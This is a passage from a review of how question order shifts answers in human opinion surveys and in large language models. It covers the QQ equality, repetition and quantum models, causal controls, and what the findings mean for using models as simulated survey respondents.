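The measure can also miss assimilation and contrast. Cai and colleagues compare the gap between the two projects in one order with the gap in the other:

(near in first position − far in second) − (near in second position − far in first) = −(order effect on near + order effect on far)

If one answer rises and the other falls by the same amount when asked second, the effects cancel on this measure. They would nearly cancel in the Clinton and Gore poll. Clinton trailed Gore by 10 points among people asked about Clinton first (50% to 60%) and by 11 among those asked about Gore first (57% to 68%). These gaps differ by only 1 point, although Clinton's figure was 7 points higher when he came second and Gore's was 8 points lower.

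The owner-renter measure has the same limitation, and it also cancels any effect that owners and renters share. People's answers about the two housing projects may therefore have shown assimilation or contrast even though the reported change was close to zero. For models, the large shifts in the overall effect of distance mean either that both answers moved in the same direction or that one moved much more than the other. Determining which requires the separate marginal order effects for the near and far projects, and the existing data should be enough to calculate them.

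### Comparisons of men and women, and of countries

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) also found that order affected models and people differently. The study gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o scenarios about people in three professions, presenting either a man or a woman first. Order had no significant effect on human ratings, but it accounted for about 12% of the otherwise unexplained variation in Claude's ratings and 27% in GPT-4o's. The effect also differed strongly between professions in both models, but not in people.

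These percentages may exaggerate how far the ratings moved, because repeated runs of a model usually vary much less than answers from different people. Cohen's *d* was so large in the gift experiment with GPT-3.5 for the same reason. Comparing the average ratings in each order would avoid this exaggeration.

An earlier study tested order within a single question. In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Itamar Gati had asked people to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20. People gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first, so North Korea seemed more similar to China than China did to North Korea. The usual explanation is that people start from the first country's features, and China has many that North Korea lacks, such as its size and large economy.

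In *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with eight models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They tested each model with three wordings and four temperatures, for 96 combinations in total. They also put both orders into one prompt, expecting a human-like model to give the same rating twice.

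By their standard, only Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 matched people, Llama 3 8B at two of the four temperatures and GPT-4 at one. In both models, the effect disappeared at other settings.

Even this limited match could be due to chance. Uprety and colleagues list eight combinations with a significant effect in the human direction, but 96 tests at the 5% level would produce about five significant results even if order had no effect. The smallest of the eight p-values was 0.017, which is unremarkable among 96 tests. The models are also several generations old.

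## Do order effects in models obey the regularity found in human data?

The direction of an order effect varies from one pair of questions to another, in people as well as in models. Human answers nevertheless follow a regularity that holds across several of Moore's patterns. It concerns how often a person's two answers disagree, meaning "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. According to the QQ equality (short for "quantum question"), this happens equally often in both orders:

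P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A)

The disagreement gap is the left side minus the right side, and it is zero when the equality holds. Probability theory does not require it to be zero, because the two sides come from different halves of the sample.

For the Clinton-Gore poll, Wang and Busemeyer give the joint answers of everyone who said yes or no to both questions:

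| | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to both | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| "Yes" to Clinton, "no" to Gore | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| "No" to Clinton, "yes" to Gore | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| "No" to both | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Answers disagree | 22.1% | 22.5% |

Both men did better when Gore came first. More people said yes to both and fewer said no to both, but the share who said yes to one and no to the other hardly changed. The standard error of that change is nearly 3 percentage points, so this poll alone could not rule out a true change of 5 points.

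### The evidence from people

Wang and Busemeyer tested the equality on all four of Moore's polls and on two laboratory experiments of their own.

| Questions (A, B) | People | Disagreement, A first | Disagreement, B first | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | 879 | 22.1% | 22.5% | −0.3 |
| Gingrich, Dole | 814 | 40.3% | 40.6% | −0.3 |
| White people's dislike, black people's dislike | 945 | 17.9% | 19.8% | −1.9 |
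| Rose, Jackson | 968 | 34.2% | 19.0% | +15.1 |
| Racial dislike, laboratory | 224 | 35.3% | 27.8% | +7.6 |
| Affirmative action for minorities, for women, laboratory | 224 | 20.3% | 16.0% | +4.3 |

Only the Rose-Jackson gap is statistically significant. The laboratory results are weak support because, with 224 people, even a 10-point gap could be due to chance.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) then ran a much larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, analysing 70 national surveys, with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and two laboratory experiments. The equality held closely across these 72 datasets. According to Inside Science, four of the surveys came from Gallup and 66 from Pew. A single survey measures the gap imprecisely, but a general tendency to disagree more in one order should have shown up across 70 of them.

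### Why a quantum model predicts the equality

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a model that applies the probability rules of quantum physics to beliefs. It represents a person's belief as an arrow. Each question has two axes at right angles, one for "yes" and one for "no", and the probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the chosen axis, and this new position determines the probabilities for the next question. Order matters because the two questions have different axes.

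In their simplest example, the axes for Clinton are 45 degrees from those for Gore. The probability of "yes" is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when the question comes first. After either answer, the arrow lies midway between the axes of the second question, so the probability of "yes" to that question is 0.50. Moving a question from first to second therefore lowers "yes" by 20 points for Clinton and 46 for Gore. The two answers still disagree half the time in both orders, because the disagreement rate depends only on the angle between the axes, which is the same in either order.

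The result also holds in more dimensions. If A and B are the projections onto "yes" for each question, the probability of disagreement depends on them only through A + B − AB − BA, which stays the same when A and B are swapped. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, so the model could not be fitted to the survey data.

The simplest version of the model, which has two dimensions, nevertheless fails on the Clinton-Gore poll. It predicts that people switch answers equally often after every first answer. In the poll, 8% switched after a "yes" to Clinton, 38% after a "no" to Clinton, 26% after a "yes" to Gore, and 11% after a "no" to Gore. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016) derived further equations that the simplest quantum models must satisfy. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2015), in *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements*,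 found that the Clinton-Gore data strongly violate other equalities that follow from their quantum case. Models with more dimensions can avoid some of these requirements, but they make fewer predictions.

### The Rose-Jackson exception

Before each baseball question, interviewers said why the player was ineligible for the Hall of Fame. They cited charges that Pete Rose had gambled on games and that Shoeless Joe Jackson had taken money to fix the 1919 World Series. Wang and Busemeyer argue that this background explains the 15-point gap. Their derivation assumes that only the answer to the first question changes the context for the second, but here people also received new information between the questions. Innovations Report's *Quantum theory reveals puzzling pattern in how people respond to some surveys* attributes the same restriction to Wang and notes that this poll was not among the 70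 surveys.

The explanation is reasonable, but it shows only that the equality could fail in this poll, not that it had to. Most of the gap comes from people who would admit Rose but not Jackson. They made up 32.4% of the sample when Rose came first and 12.3% when Jackson did. Repeating the poll without the background information would test the explanation directly.

Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi fit both the Clinton-Gore and the Rose-Jackson polls exactly, without such an exemption, using a more general, non-quantum model. They show that such models can also obey the QQ equality. However, they set the model's parameters using the same polls, so the exact fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

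### Repetition gives the same equality

Plain repetition, which can imitate even-handedness, also produces the equality. If a fraction *r* of respondents repeat their first answer and the rest answer afresh, only the fresh answers can disagree, so

disagreement = (1 − *r*) × [P(yes to A) × P(no to B) + P(no to A) × P(yes to B)]

where all four probabilities are those for first position. Swapping A and B leaves the result unchanged. Kang proves that the equality therefore holds exactly, whatever the value of *r* and however popular each answer is.

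The Clinton-Gore poll gives first-position rates of 0.50 and 0.68. With *r* = 0.4:

- Clinton in second position: 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.572, a rise of about 7 points
- Gore in second position: 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.608, a fall of about 7 points
- disagreement in either order: 0.6 × (0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68) = 0.30

The predicted shifts are close to the observed +7 and −8, but the predicted disagreement is well above the observed 0.22. Raising *r* to 0.56 would correct the disagreement but increase the shifts to about 10 points.

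One reason for the mismatch is that the model gives every respondent the same probabilities, whereas real people who trust Clinton tend to trust Gore too. Suppose instead that half the sample says yes to Clinton with probability 0.75 and to Gore with probability 0.95, and the other half with probabilities 0.25 and 0.41. The averages are still 0.50 and 0.68, and with *r* = 0.4 the shifts are still about 7 points, but disagreement falls to 0.22 in both orders. These groups are hypothetical, but they show that the poll's main figures don't require a quantum explanation.

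Wang and colleagues rejected repetition as an explanation because the shifts in human data hardly grew with the difference between the two first-position rates. A single repetition rate also can't produce the additive pattern in Moore's poll on racial dislike.

This evidence counts against a single repetition rate for all people and answers, but not against repetition in general. Suppose people in the racial poll repeated a "many" or "almost all" answer 88% of the time and an "only a few" answer 43% of the time. The poll's two percentages would then rise by 14 and 8 points, not far from the observed 12 and 10. The answers would disagree 18% of the time in one order and 16% in the other, a gap too small for that poll to detect. A fit with two adjustable rates proves little by itself, but it shows that repetition can produce an additive pattern with almost equal disagreement in the two orders.

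*Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, a published reply to Wang and colleagues, presents a class of repeat-choice models that predict the equality, or make it very likely, and fit the whole set of surveys about as well as the quantum model does. It also argues that pooling unlike respondents can lead researchers to wrongly reject some of these models. For example, the contrast between Gingrich and Dole could come from repetition if the people who repeated their answers were mainly those who trusted Gingrich more.

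Moreira and Wichert reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They can reproduce the quantum model's results with a classical model that also uses projections, because the calculation doesn't involve quantum interference. They recommend the classical model to researchers who only want predictions, and the quantum model to those who want to connect order effects to a more general theory.

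A separate dispute concerns people who answer question A, then B, then A again. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* argues that the conventional quantum model can't explain both order effects and people's tendency to repeat their original answer to A, because in the model, answering B should make the answer to A uncertain again. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested the model's prediction with 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and reported results that support it. The debate continues, and *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* (2026) still treats the QQ equality as a signature of quantum-like structure.

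### Kang's verdicts for a language model

Kang calculated the disagreement gap for all 18 question pairs in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The probabilities have no sampling error, so instead of using a significance test, Kang counted a pair as satisfying the equality if its gap was within 2 percentage points of zero. Under the direct framing, with both label mappings averaged, 13 pairs violated the equality and 5 satisfied it.

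This count isn't directly comparable with the human evidence, because a typical poll can't measure the gap to within 2 points. Both of Wang and Busemeyer's laboratory experiments would count as violations under Kang's rule. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. In 11 of the model's 13 violations, the gap exceeded the 15-point gap in the Rose-Jackson poll, and in the 1995 pair it was 98 points.

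The result for a given pair also depended on the label mapping and the framing. For Clinton and Gore, the average gap was +18 points, but it was −56 under one label mapping and +92 under the other. Swapping the letters changed the verdict in 4 of the 13 lettered pairs. Of the eight pairs Kang ran under both framings, four violated the equality under the direct framing and six under the respondent framing. The gap for the 1979 pair went from −1 point to −100, the largest possible.

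Three of the five pairs that satisfied the equality did so only because order had almost no effect on the model's answers. One of these pairs, on affirmative action, used the same questions as Wang and Busemeyer's laboratory experiment. Among their participants, when the question came second rather than first, support for programmes for racial minorities rose from 52.5% to 59.4%, and support for programmes for women fell from 69.8% to 64.4%. Those shifts are not significant in an experiment that small, but an earlier national survey had found the same pattern. The model's two shifts added up to less than 1 point, so it satisfied the equality without reproducing the order effect.

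### Why the verdicts don't identify a mechanism

The other two pairs satisfied the equality despite total shifts of 41 and 77 points. The equality depends only on how often the two answers match, so it can hold even when both answers change. If a model always answers yes to both questions in one order and no to both in the other, the yes rate for each question changes by 100 points, but the two answers always match in both orders. In the pair with the 77-point total, the model's two answers always matched, so the equality had to hold regardless of why they matched.

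A completely saturated model satisfies the equality when order flips both answers or neither. When order flips only one, the model violates the equality by 100 points, because the answers match in one order and disagree in the other. In 6 of the 13 violations, the gap equals the total shift to within half a point, as it would if only one answer moved under each label mapping.

Many mechanisms could flip one answer or both, including repetition, a preference for one letter, and a strong reaction to one question, so Kang does not infer a mechanism from either result. A violation of the equality rules out the standard quantum model as a description of those answers, but more general quantum models can violate it.

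Kang also checked whether any gap was larger than the total shift. Flipping an answer can change whether a pair of answers matches, so the flips needed to explain the shifts can also explain a gap of up to the same size. A larger gap would require additional changes that cancel out in the percentages, which Kang calls residual contextuality. No pair showed it with certainty under either framing, although a few were too close to the boundary to classify.

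### Data that would make the test informative

The disagreement gap is informative only if the model's answers vary. A varied set of personas could provide this variation, as long as the same personas answer in both orders with the same weights. Kang proves that if every persona satisfies the equality, the whole sample does too. The reverse isn't true, because a gap of +30 points in half the personas and −30 in the other half would average to zero. Researchers should therefore report the gap for separate groups of personas and for each label mapping, as well as for the total.

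The test also needs many question pairs, some with similar first-position rates and some with very different ones. Kang's formulas show how the predictions then separate:

| Mechanism | Shifts in the two answers | Disagreement gap |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "yes" and "no" equally often | Equal and opposite | Zero |
| Repeats "yes" more often than "no" | Their sum is positive | Grows with the difference between first-position rates |
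| Repeats more often in one order than in the other | Opposite but unequal | Can appear even when first-position rates are equal |
| Gives the opposite of its last answer with a fixed probability | Depend on both first-position rates | Zero |

Two of these mechanisms produce a gap of zero, so researchers must consider the gap together with the probability of switching after each possible first answer. Kang's method of committing both answers measures that probability directly. If a researcher samples answers instead, measuring the gap to within 2 points would take about 3,300 simulated respondents per order, assuming their answers disagree as often as those in the Clinton-Gore poll.

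## Why does an earlier question change a model's later answer?

Very different mechanisms can produce the same order effect, and even the same result on the QQ equality. Changing one part of the conversation at a time and checking whether the later answer changes is a more direct way to find the cause. At least five causes are plausible, and each implies a prediction that can be tested with a control.

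| Possible cause | Prediction | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a committed answer | The later answer depends on which answer came before it and usually agrees with it | Swap the committed answer and leave the question as it is |
| Reacting to the earlier topic | The later answer shifts equally after a "yes" and after a "no" | Show the earlier question without an answer |
| Carrying over the answer letter | The model chooses A again even if A now means the opposite | Swap the letters between the two questions |
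| Applying a norm learned from human text | The effect appears only in pairs that the norm covers | Use unrelated questions, or reverse the wording of the second one |
| Recalling the published experiment | The shifts resemble the published ones and disappear in unfamiliar material | Change the names and the content |

Several causes can operate at once. A model could react to the topic of the first question and also repeat its answer, for example.

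### Swapping the committed answer

In the most thorough version of this control, Armstrong compared two conversations that differed only in a single token, the "yes" or "no" given to the first question, so nothing else could explain a difference in the second answer. Swapping that token changed the probability of a second "yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, and by 71 points in the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. The first answer is therefore a cause of order effects in these models, although in many question pairs it pushed the second answer the opposite way.

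Armstrong also looked for the source of the effect inside the models. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the difference between the lists for "yes" and "no" defines a direction in the space of possible lists. He removed one such direction, averaged over questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups, from a range of the model's layers. This left at most 15% of the effect in any instruction-tuned model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75%.

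This suggests that the model carries forward a general signal of having said "yes" or "no" rather than a particular opinion about chess or tofu. Whether the second answer agreed with the first depended mainly on how that signal affected the answer to the second question. In a few of the models, removing the same direction also changed many answers to questions asked alone, so it seems to carry part of a model's general inclination to say "yes".

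### Showing the question without an answer

Armstrong's comparison can't detect a reaction to the topic. The first question is the same in both conversations, so anything it does regardless of the answer cancels out. Detecting it requires a third condition, in which the model sees question A but gives no answer to it. The marginal order effect on question B then splits into two parts:

order effect on B = (B after unanswered A − B alone) + (B after answered A − B after unanswered A)

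Suppose 50% of answers to question B are "yes" when B comes first and 66% are "yes" when it follows question A. If the share is 58% when A is shown but left unanswered, A's topic accounts for 8 of the 16 points and the model's answer to A accounts for the other 8. The answer's average effect could be close to zero even if the answer matters, because a "yes" and a "no" to A may push answers to B in opposite directions. Researchers therefore also need to compare answers to B after a "yes" to A with those after a "no".

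*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this control. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. They varied the order of the blocks and whether the model rated the defendant's guilt only at the end or also after the first block. Each model completed 720 trials. The human comparison data came from an earlier experiment with 120 lawyers, judges and laypeople in Poland.

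The table shows average final ratings on a scale from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In each cell, the first figure is the rating without an intermediate judgment and the second is the rating with one.

| Respondents | Incriminating evidence first | Change | Exonerating evidence first | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 → 4.00 | −0.54 | 5.38 → 5.77 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 → 4.24 | +0.70 | 4.77 → 6.04 | +1.27 |
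| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 → 4.75 | −0.04 | 5.02 → 5.35 | +0.33 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher guilt ratings when the incriminating evidence came last. When they made no intermediate judgment, the difference was 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2. The order of the evidence therefore affects the rating even when there is no earlier answer to stay consistent with.

The intermediate judgment affected people and GPT-4o differently. In people, it strengthened the influence of the latest evidence, lowering the final rating when that evidence was exonerating and raising it when it was incriminating. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders. The intermediate rating was probably high after incriminating evidence and low after exonerating evidence. If so, people's final ratings moved away from their earlier ones in both orders, while GPT-4o's moved toward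 the earlier rating when the incriminating evidence came first and away from it when the exonerating evidence came first, so sticking to an earlier answer can't explain the whole pattern.

GPT-5.2 was less sensitive to both manipulations. An intermediate judgment made almost no difference to its rating when the incriminating evidence came first, and raised the rating about as much as in people when that evidence came last. This result is closer to the human pattern but reproduces only half of it. The similarities between people and models are also hard to measure precisely, because the combined analysis did not find a significant difference in how much the intermediate judgment magnified the order effect.

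Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly reduced its order effect by 0.32 points, but the effect remained significant. Asking it to act as a legal expert or to be ready to justify its rating made no reliable difference.

### A long run of earlier judgments

If giving one answer can affect the next, a long run of similar answers might have a greater effect. *AMEL* tested this on 12 models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in about 84,000 calls. The 63 test items were pieces of code, forum comments and meals, each with a yes-or-no question such as "Is this a healthy choice?" The models judged every item both in a fresh conversation and after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 other judgments. The answers in each history were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

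The score for each mostly-"yes" or mostly-"no" history is the share of answers that match the history's majority, minus the share that give the same answer in a fresh conversation. When an item's assigned verdict agreed with that majority, the score was +0.055, or 5.5 percentage points toward the majority, which *AMEL* classes as assimilation. When the verdict disagreed, the score was −0.116. *AMEL* calls this contrast and explains it as the model staying close to the evidence in the item, but a model that only did that would score zero.

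A general drift toward "yes" would explain both figures more simply. Two-thirds of the items had "yes" as their assigned verdict, so most items that agreed with the history followed mostly "yes" answers, and most that disagreed followed mostly "no" answers. The scores for the two kinds of history are nearly the same as those above, at +0.053 for mostly "yes" and −0.113 for mostly "no". Under the paper's formula, both scores mean that "yes" became more common.

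The paper's text describes the drift as toward "no", which contradicts the formula. A follow-up with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B supports the formula, because the probability of "yes" as the first word rose after both kinds of history. *AMEL* is therefore good evidence that earlier judgments change later ones, but much weaker evidence for its main conclusion, that they pull later verdicts toward the more common earlier answer.

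The number of earlier judgments made almost no difference to the score (the correlation was −0.001), and five one-sided judgments had about the same effect whether they came at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end, or were spread through it. The shortest history had five turns, though, so the experiment can't show whether a single earlier question, as in a split-ballot pair, would have the full effect. The probabilities in Llama 3.2 3B also moved further after 50 turns than after five, so the effect may level off later in some models than in others.

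When *AMEL* replaced 50 evenly split judgments with factual questions, such as the capital of France, the shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 0.45 to 0.18 in Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the effect in these two models therefore came from the earlier judgments rather than from just having a prior conversation.

*AMEL* also tried to separate the word "no" from its meaning. Answering "no" rejects the code when the question is "Is this code production-ready?" but approves it when the question is "Should this code be rejected?" A history of "no" answers should affect a model the same way under both questions if the model carries over the word, but differently if it carries over the approval or rejection. The results leaned toward the word in GPT-4.1 Nano and toward the meaning in Llama 3.2 3B, but with only 21 items per model, neither result was statistically reliable.

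Armstrong used "true" and "false" as answers instead of "yes" and "no". In Kang's model, under the survey instructions, the first answer pushed the second in its own direction in 18% of pairs with "true" and "false" and 12% with "yes" and "no", so the effect evidently doesn't depend on the word "yes". But both questions in a conversation used the same answer words, so the test can't separate repeating a word from repeating a judgment. For Kang's survey pairs, swapping the answer letters between questions would separate the two.

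### Earlier ratings as a standard of comparison

Earlier questions can also change how a model uses a numerical rating scale. Marks and Vollberg (*The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, 2026) asked models to rate how happy or unhappy they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated the amounts in separate prompts, one at a time with their earlier ratings visible, or all together in one prompt. The ratings measure how a model translates amounts of money into reported feelings, and are not evidence that it feels anything.

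Marks and Vollberg fitted curves in which the rating is proportional to a power of the amount. A power of 1 means doubling the amount doubles the rating, while a power near zero means the amount hardly affects the rating.

| Presentation | Fitted power | Approximate ratio of the rating for £12 to that for £0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | 0.16 to 0.20 | 2 |
| Earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 6 |
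| All together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 44 |

The ratios use the midpoint of each range. The amounts differ by a factor of 60, so the ratings were close to proportional only when the models could compare all the amounts at once. A second experiment about gains and losses on shares showed the same progression.

The earlier amounts and ratings probably gave the model a standard of comparison, so that a £12 win no longer received almost the same rating as a much smaller one. People's ratings can also become more proportional when they judge several things together. Repetition doesn't explain the change well, because repeating earlier ratings would flatten the curve, and neither does the topic, because every question was about money. But the earlier amounts and ratings always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. A condition with only the amounts, like a question shown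 without its answer, would help separate their effects.

### Changing the names

The remaining possibility is that a model has read about the original experiment. Kang's experiment included three renamed survey pairs to test for this. The table compares the total order effect in each original pair with that in its renamed copy, in percentage points averaged over both label mappings. The last two columns give the difference under each mapping.

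| Survey pair | Original | Copy | Difference | Difference, first mapping | Difference, second mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore (copy: Blair and Brown) | 74 | 80 | 6 | 100 | 88 |
| 1995 pair | 98 | 0 | 98 | 96 | 100 |
| Third pair | 31 | 60 | 29 | 40 | 97 |

Only the 1995 pair exceeded Kang's 30-point threshold, and an alert required two pairs. But the third pair missed the threshold by less than 2 points, and all three pairs would have exceeded it under either label mapping alone. The average for Clinton and Gore looks similar to the average for Blair and Brown only because large differences under the two mappings offset each other.

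An alert would not have proved recall either. The model has different opinions about the new names, and in a saturated model a slight change of opinion can flip an answer completely. If such flips pushed each pair past the threshold half the time, three pairs would trigger the alert in half of all experiments, even with no recall, so Kang treats the check as descriptive. The check also can't rule out memories of the topic itself.

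Recall of the published Clinton-Gore poll is a poor explanation for the effect in Kang's model. A model that recalled it should have reduced Gore's lead, as people did, but Kang's model increased it.

A stronger test would vary separately whether the prompt identifies the experiment and whether the material is familiar. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) did this with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary task. When the prompt identified the Asch experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3% of trials with lines and 39.2% with invented strings of symbols. Two Llama models followed the group in less than 1% of trials under all four conditions.

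Replacing the familiar lines with symbols was more informative when Bose also told the models to be warm and cooperative. With the experiment still named, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with the lines but only 3.8% with the symbols, as expected if it was recalling the original materials. In gpt-oss-120B, the rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%. Bose warns that the name can act as an instruction as well as a reminder, since "conformity experiment" suggests that the participant should conform.

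These trials tested the influence of other people's answers rather than an earlier question, but the same design would suit the Clinton-Gore pair. A researcher could mention or omit the question-order experiment, and use either the real names or invented politicians with short descriptions. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) adds another useful check by asking the model afterwards whether it recognises the study. If recognition causes a human-like result, models that recognise a study should reproduce it better.

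### How do these causes compare with the human ones?

Psychologists usually attribute order effects in people to what they can easily recall, the rules of conversation, and the wish to look consistent. Each of these seems to have a counterpart in models, but the similar effects may have different causes.

An earlier question can give certain material more weight in a model, as it does in people, but the model doesn't have to recall that material from a fading memory because the whole conversation is still in its input. Bessis and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Costabile and Klein that attributed jurors' greater reliance on late evidence partly to better memory for it. In the criminal cases, GPT-4o relied on late evidence even more than people did, although all the evidence was still in its input.

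In Tourangeau and Rasinski's study of people, scattering the inflation questions removed their effect on support for the Monetary Control Bill, but scattering the earlier judgments made no difference with models in *AMEL*. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that the models' effects come from anything like human recall.

Under survey instructions, Kang's model tends to move away from its first answer, which resembles the conversational rule against repeating oneself. But Armstrong found that the general "yes" signal moved that model's answers toward "no" on 96% of questions, even though his pairs were not built as a part and a whole. A conversational rule should have a narrower effect, mainly on part-whole pairs and most strongly after a joint introduction. Nobody has yet shown that a model's answers depend on whether the questions form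 a part-whole pair or are introduced jointly.

When a model keeps to an answer it has committed to, the closest human parallel is the wish to look consistent. But even when Armstrong and Kang, not the model, supplied the first answers, those answers influenced what came next. The effect therefore requires only text that looks like the model's own earlier turn, with no concern for reputation.

In Armstrong's three base models, the first answer pushed the second in its own direction in 63% to 93% of pairs, compared with 44% to 52% in their standard instruction-tuned versions. The tendency to repeat was therefore present before any assistant training, which weakened it. The base models could have learned it from text by people who wanted to seem consistent, or because neighbouring answers in a document often agree. Comparing related with unrelated question pairs in a base model would help distinguish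 these explanations.

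## What does a match or mismatch imply for models as survey simulators?

A model can reproduce a human order effect for reasons unrelated to human memory or politeness. For some purposes, that would not matter. Someone who only wants to predict next week's poll result needs the right percentages, however the model produces them. Researchers use simulated respondents in at least three ways, and order effects matter differently in each.

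Predicting a survey as fielded means estimating the percentages its questionnaire will produce, including order effects. In the 1997 Gallup poll, Clinton received 50% when respondents were asked about him first and 57% when they were asked about Gore first. If a pollster asks everyone about Gore first, the right prediction for Clinton is therefore 57%. If the pollster rotates the two questions, the right prediction is the average of the two percentages.

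Researchers pre-test for order problems to find out, before paying for interviews, which questions will influence each other. They need the difference in answers between the two orders, so they can tolerate errors in the percentages if those errors are the same in both orders.

Estimating opinion free of order effects means finding out, for example, what people think of Clinton when nobody has just mentioned Gore. Researchers usually approximate this with the answers people give when the question comes first. That choice is partly a convention, because something always comes before a question, even if it is only the interviewer's introduction or the morning's news.

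### Four combinations of human and model effects

For any pair of questions, order may or may not change people's answers, and it may or may not change the model's.

| Order changes people's answers | Order changes the model's answers | Predicting a survey as fielded | Pre-testing for order problems | Estimating order-free opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Works only if the shifts have the same direction and similar size | Correct warning | Ask the model each question alone |
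| Yes | No | Can be right in one order at most | Missed problem | No harm, if the answer matches people's first-position answer |
| No | Yes | Can be right in one order at most | False alarm | Ask the model each question alone |
| No | No | No error from order, but the percentages may still be wrong | Correct all-clear | No error from order, but the percentages may still be wrong |

A little algebra shows how much a mismatch costs in prediction. Suppose that moving a question from first to second position changes people's answers by *h* points and the model's by *m* points. If the model's error is *e* when the question comes first, its error when the question comes second is *e* + (*m* − *h*). The two errors differ by *m* − *h*, so at least one of them must be half that size or more:

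larger error ≥ |*m* − *h*| / 2

In 1948, question order changed Americans' answers about Communist reporters by 36 points. A model that answered the same way in both orders would therefore be off by at least 18 points in one of them. For the question about Clinton, switching the order raised people's answers by 7 points and lowered those of Kang's model by 28, so the model must be off by at least 17.5 points in one order.

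Rotating the question order can hide such errors. When a survey averages results from the two orders, a model that is too high in one and too low in the other can look accurate, as Qwen 2.5 14B did in the affordable-housing experiment. The averaged result may be acceptable for predicting a rotated survey, but it doesn't show how accurate the model would be on a questionnaire with a fixed order.

For pre-testing, the four combinations are the four possible results of a screening test. If 10 of 100 question pairs have a real order problem, a model that flags 8 of those 10 and 30% of the other 90 will flag 35 pairs, only 8 of them correctly. Such a model could still be useful, because the researcher would run split-ballot experiments on 35 pairs instead of 100, though they would miss two problems. If the model flagged almost every pair, the researcher would still have to run almost all the experiments.

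Kang's small Qwen model looks closer to the second kind. Under the direct framing, order shifted the two answers by a total of roughly 15 points or more in at least 13 of the 18 pairs. Some of these shifts are correct warnings, since several pairs come from well-known order experiments. But the model's answers hardly changed on the 1979 pair, which is probably the abortion experiment, whose order effect is one of the most dependable in people. A fair test of a screening model also needs many pairs that people answer the same way in either order.

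Order-free opinion is the easiest of the three to protect from order effects, because the researcher can put each question in a separate prompt. But the answers may be less accurate, since Li and colleagues got more accurate answers from batteries of questions.

It can be hard to tell which combination applies. An effect can seem absent in people because the sample was too small, as in many of the recent repetitions of the Communist-reporter experiment. A model may also fit more than one row, because its result for a pair can depend on the framing, as it did for the 1979 pair in Kang's model.

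### Is a model without order effects a better respondent?

A model that fails to reproduce a human order effect is not necessarily a better survey respondent than a person, even though pollsters regard order effects as a nuisance and rotate questions because of them.

A model's answers can be stable but inaccurate, which undermines this argument. Question order made no significant difference to GPT-3.5's answers about relationships and life satisfaction, but in both orders its two ratings were negatively correlated, whereas people's are positively correlated. Saturation can also make a model look stable by hiding small shifts.

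Order effects are also not always mistakes. People may give a more considered answer about Communist reporters if they are first asked about American ones. A model unaffected by such comparisons, or by cues like the joint introduction in the dating experiments, would avoid a bias but fail to reproduce part of how people understand a questionnaire.

*Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined five human response biases, though not question-order effects, and found that models could be steady in one respect and erratic in another. The study tested nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation on 2,578 pairs of survey questions, each with an original and an altered version, and sampled 50 answers to each version. Some alterations were ones known to bias people, such as rewording a question to invite agreement or reversing the list of options.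 Others were typos and scrambled letters, which people can read past without changing their answers.

Tjuatja and colleagues report in their preprint that none of the nine models they tested followed the human pattern on all five biases, and that all nine changed their answers significantly in response to some of the typos or scrambled letters. The Llama 2 chat models, which had extra training based on human ratings of their output, generally reacted less than the base models to the alterations that bias people, but they reacted more to the ones that don't. Among the 29 comparisons in which both versions reacted significantly to typos or scrambling, the chat model's shift was larger in 23, and 81% larger on average. The researchers say a model without human biases could be useful for simulating a "bias-resistant" person, though not people in general.

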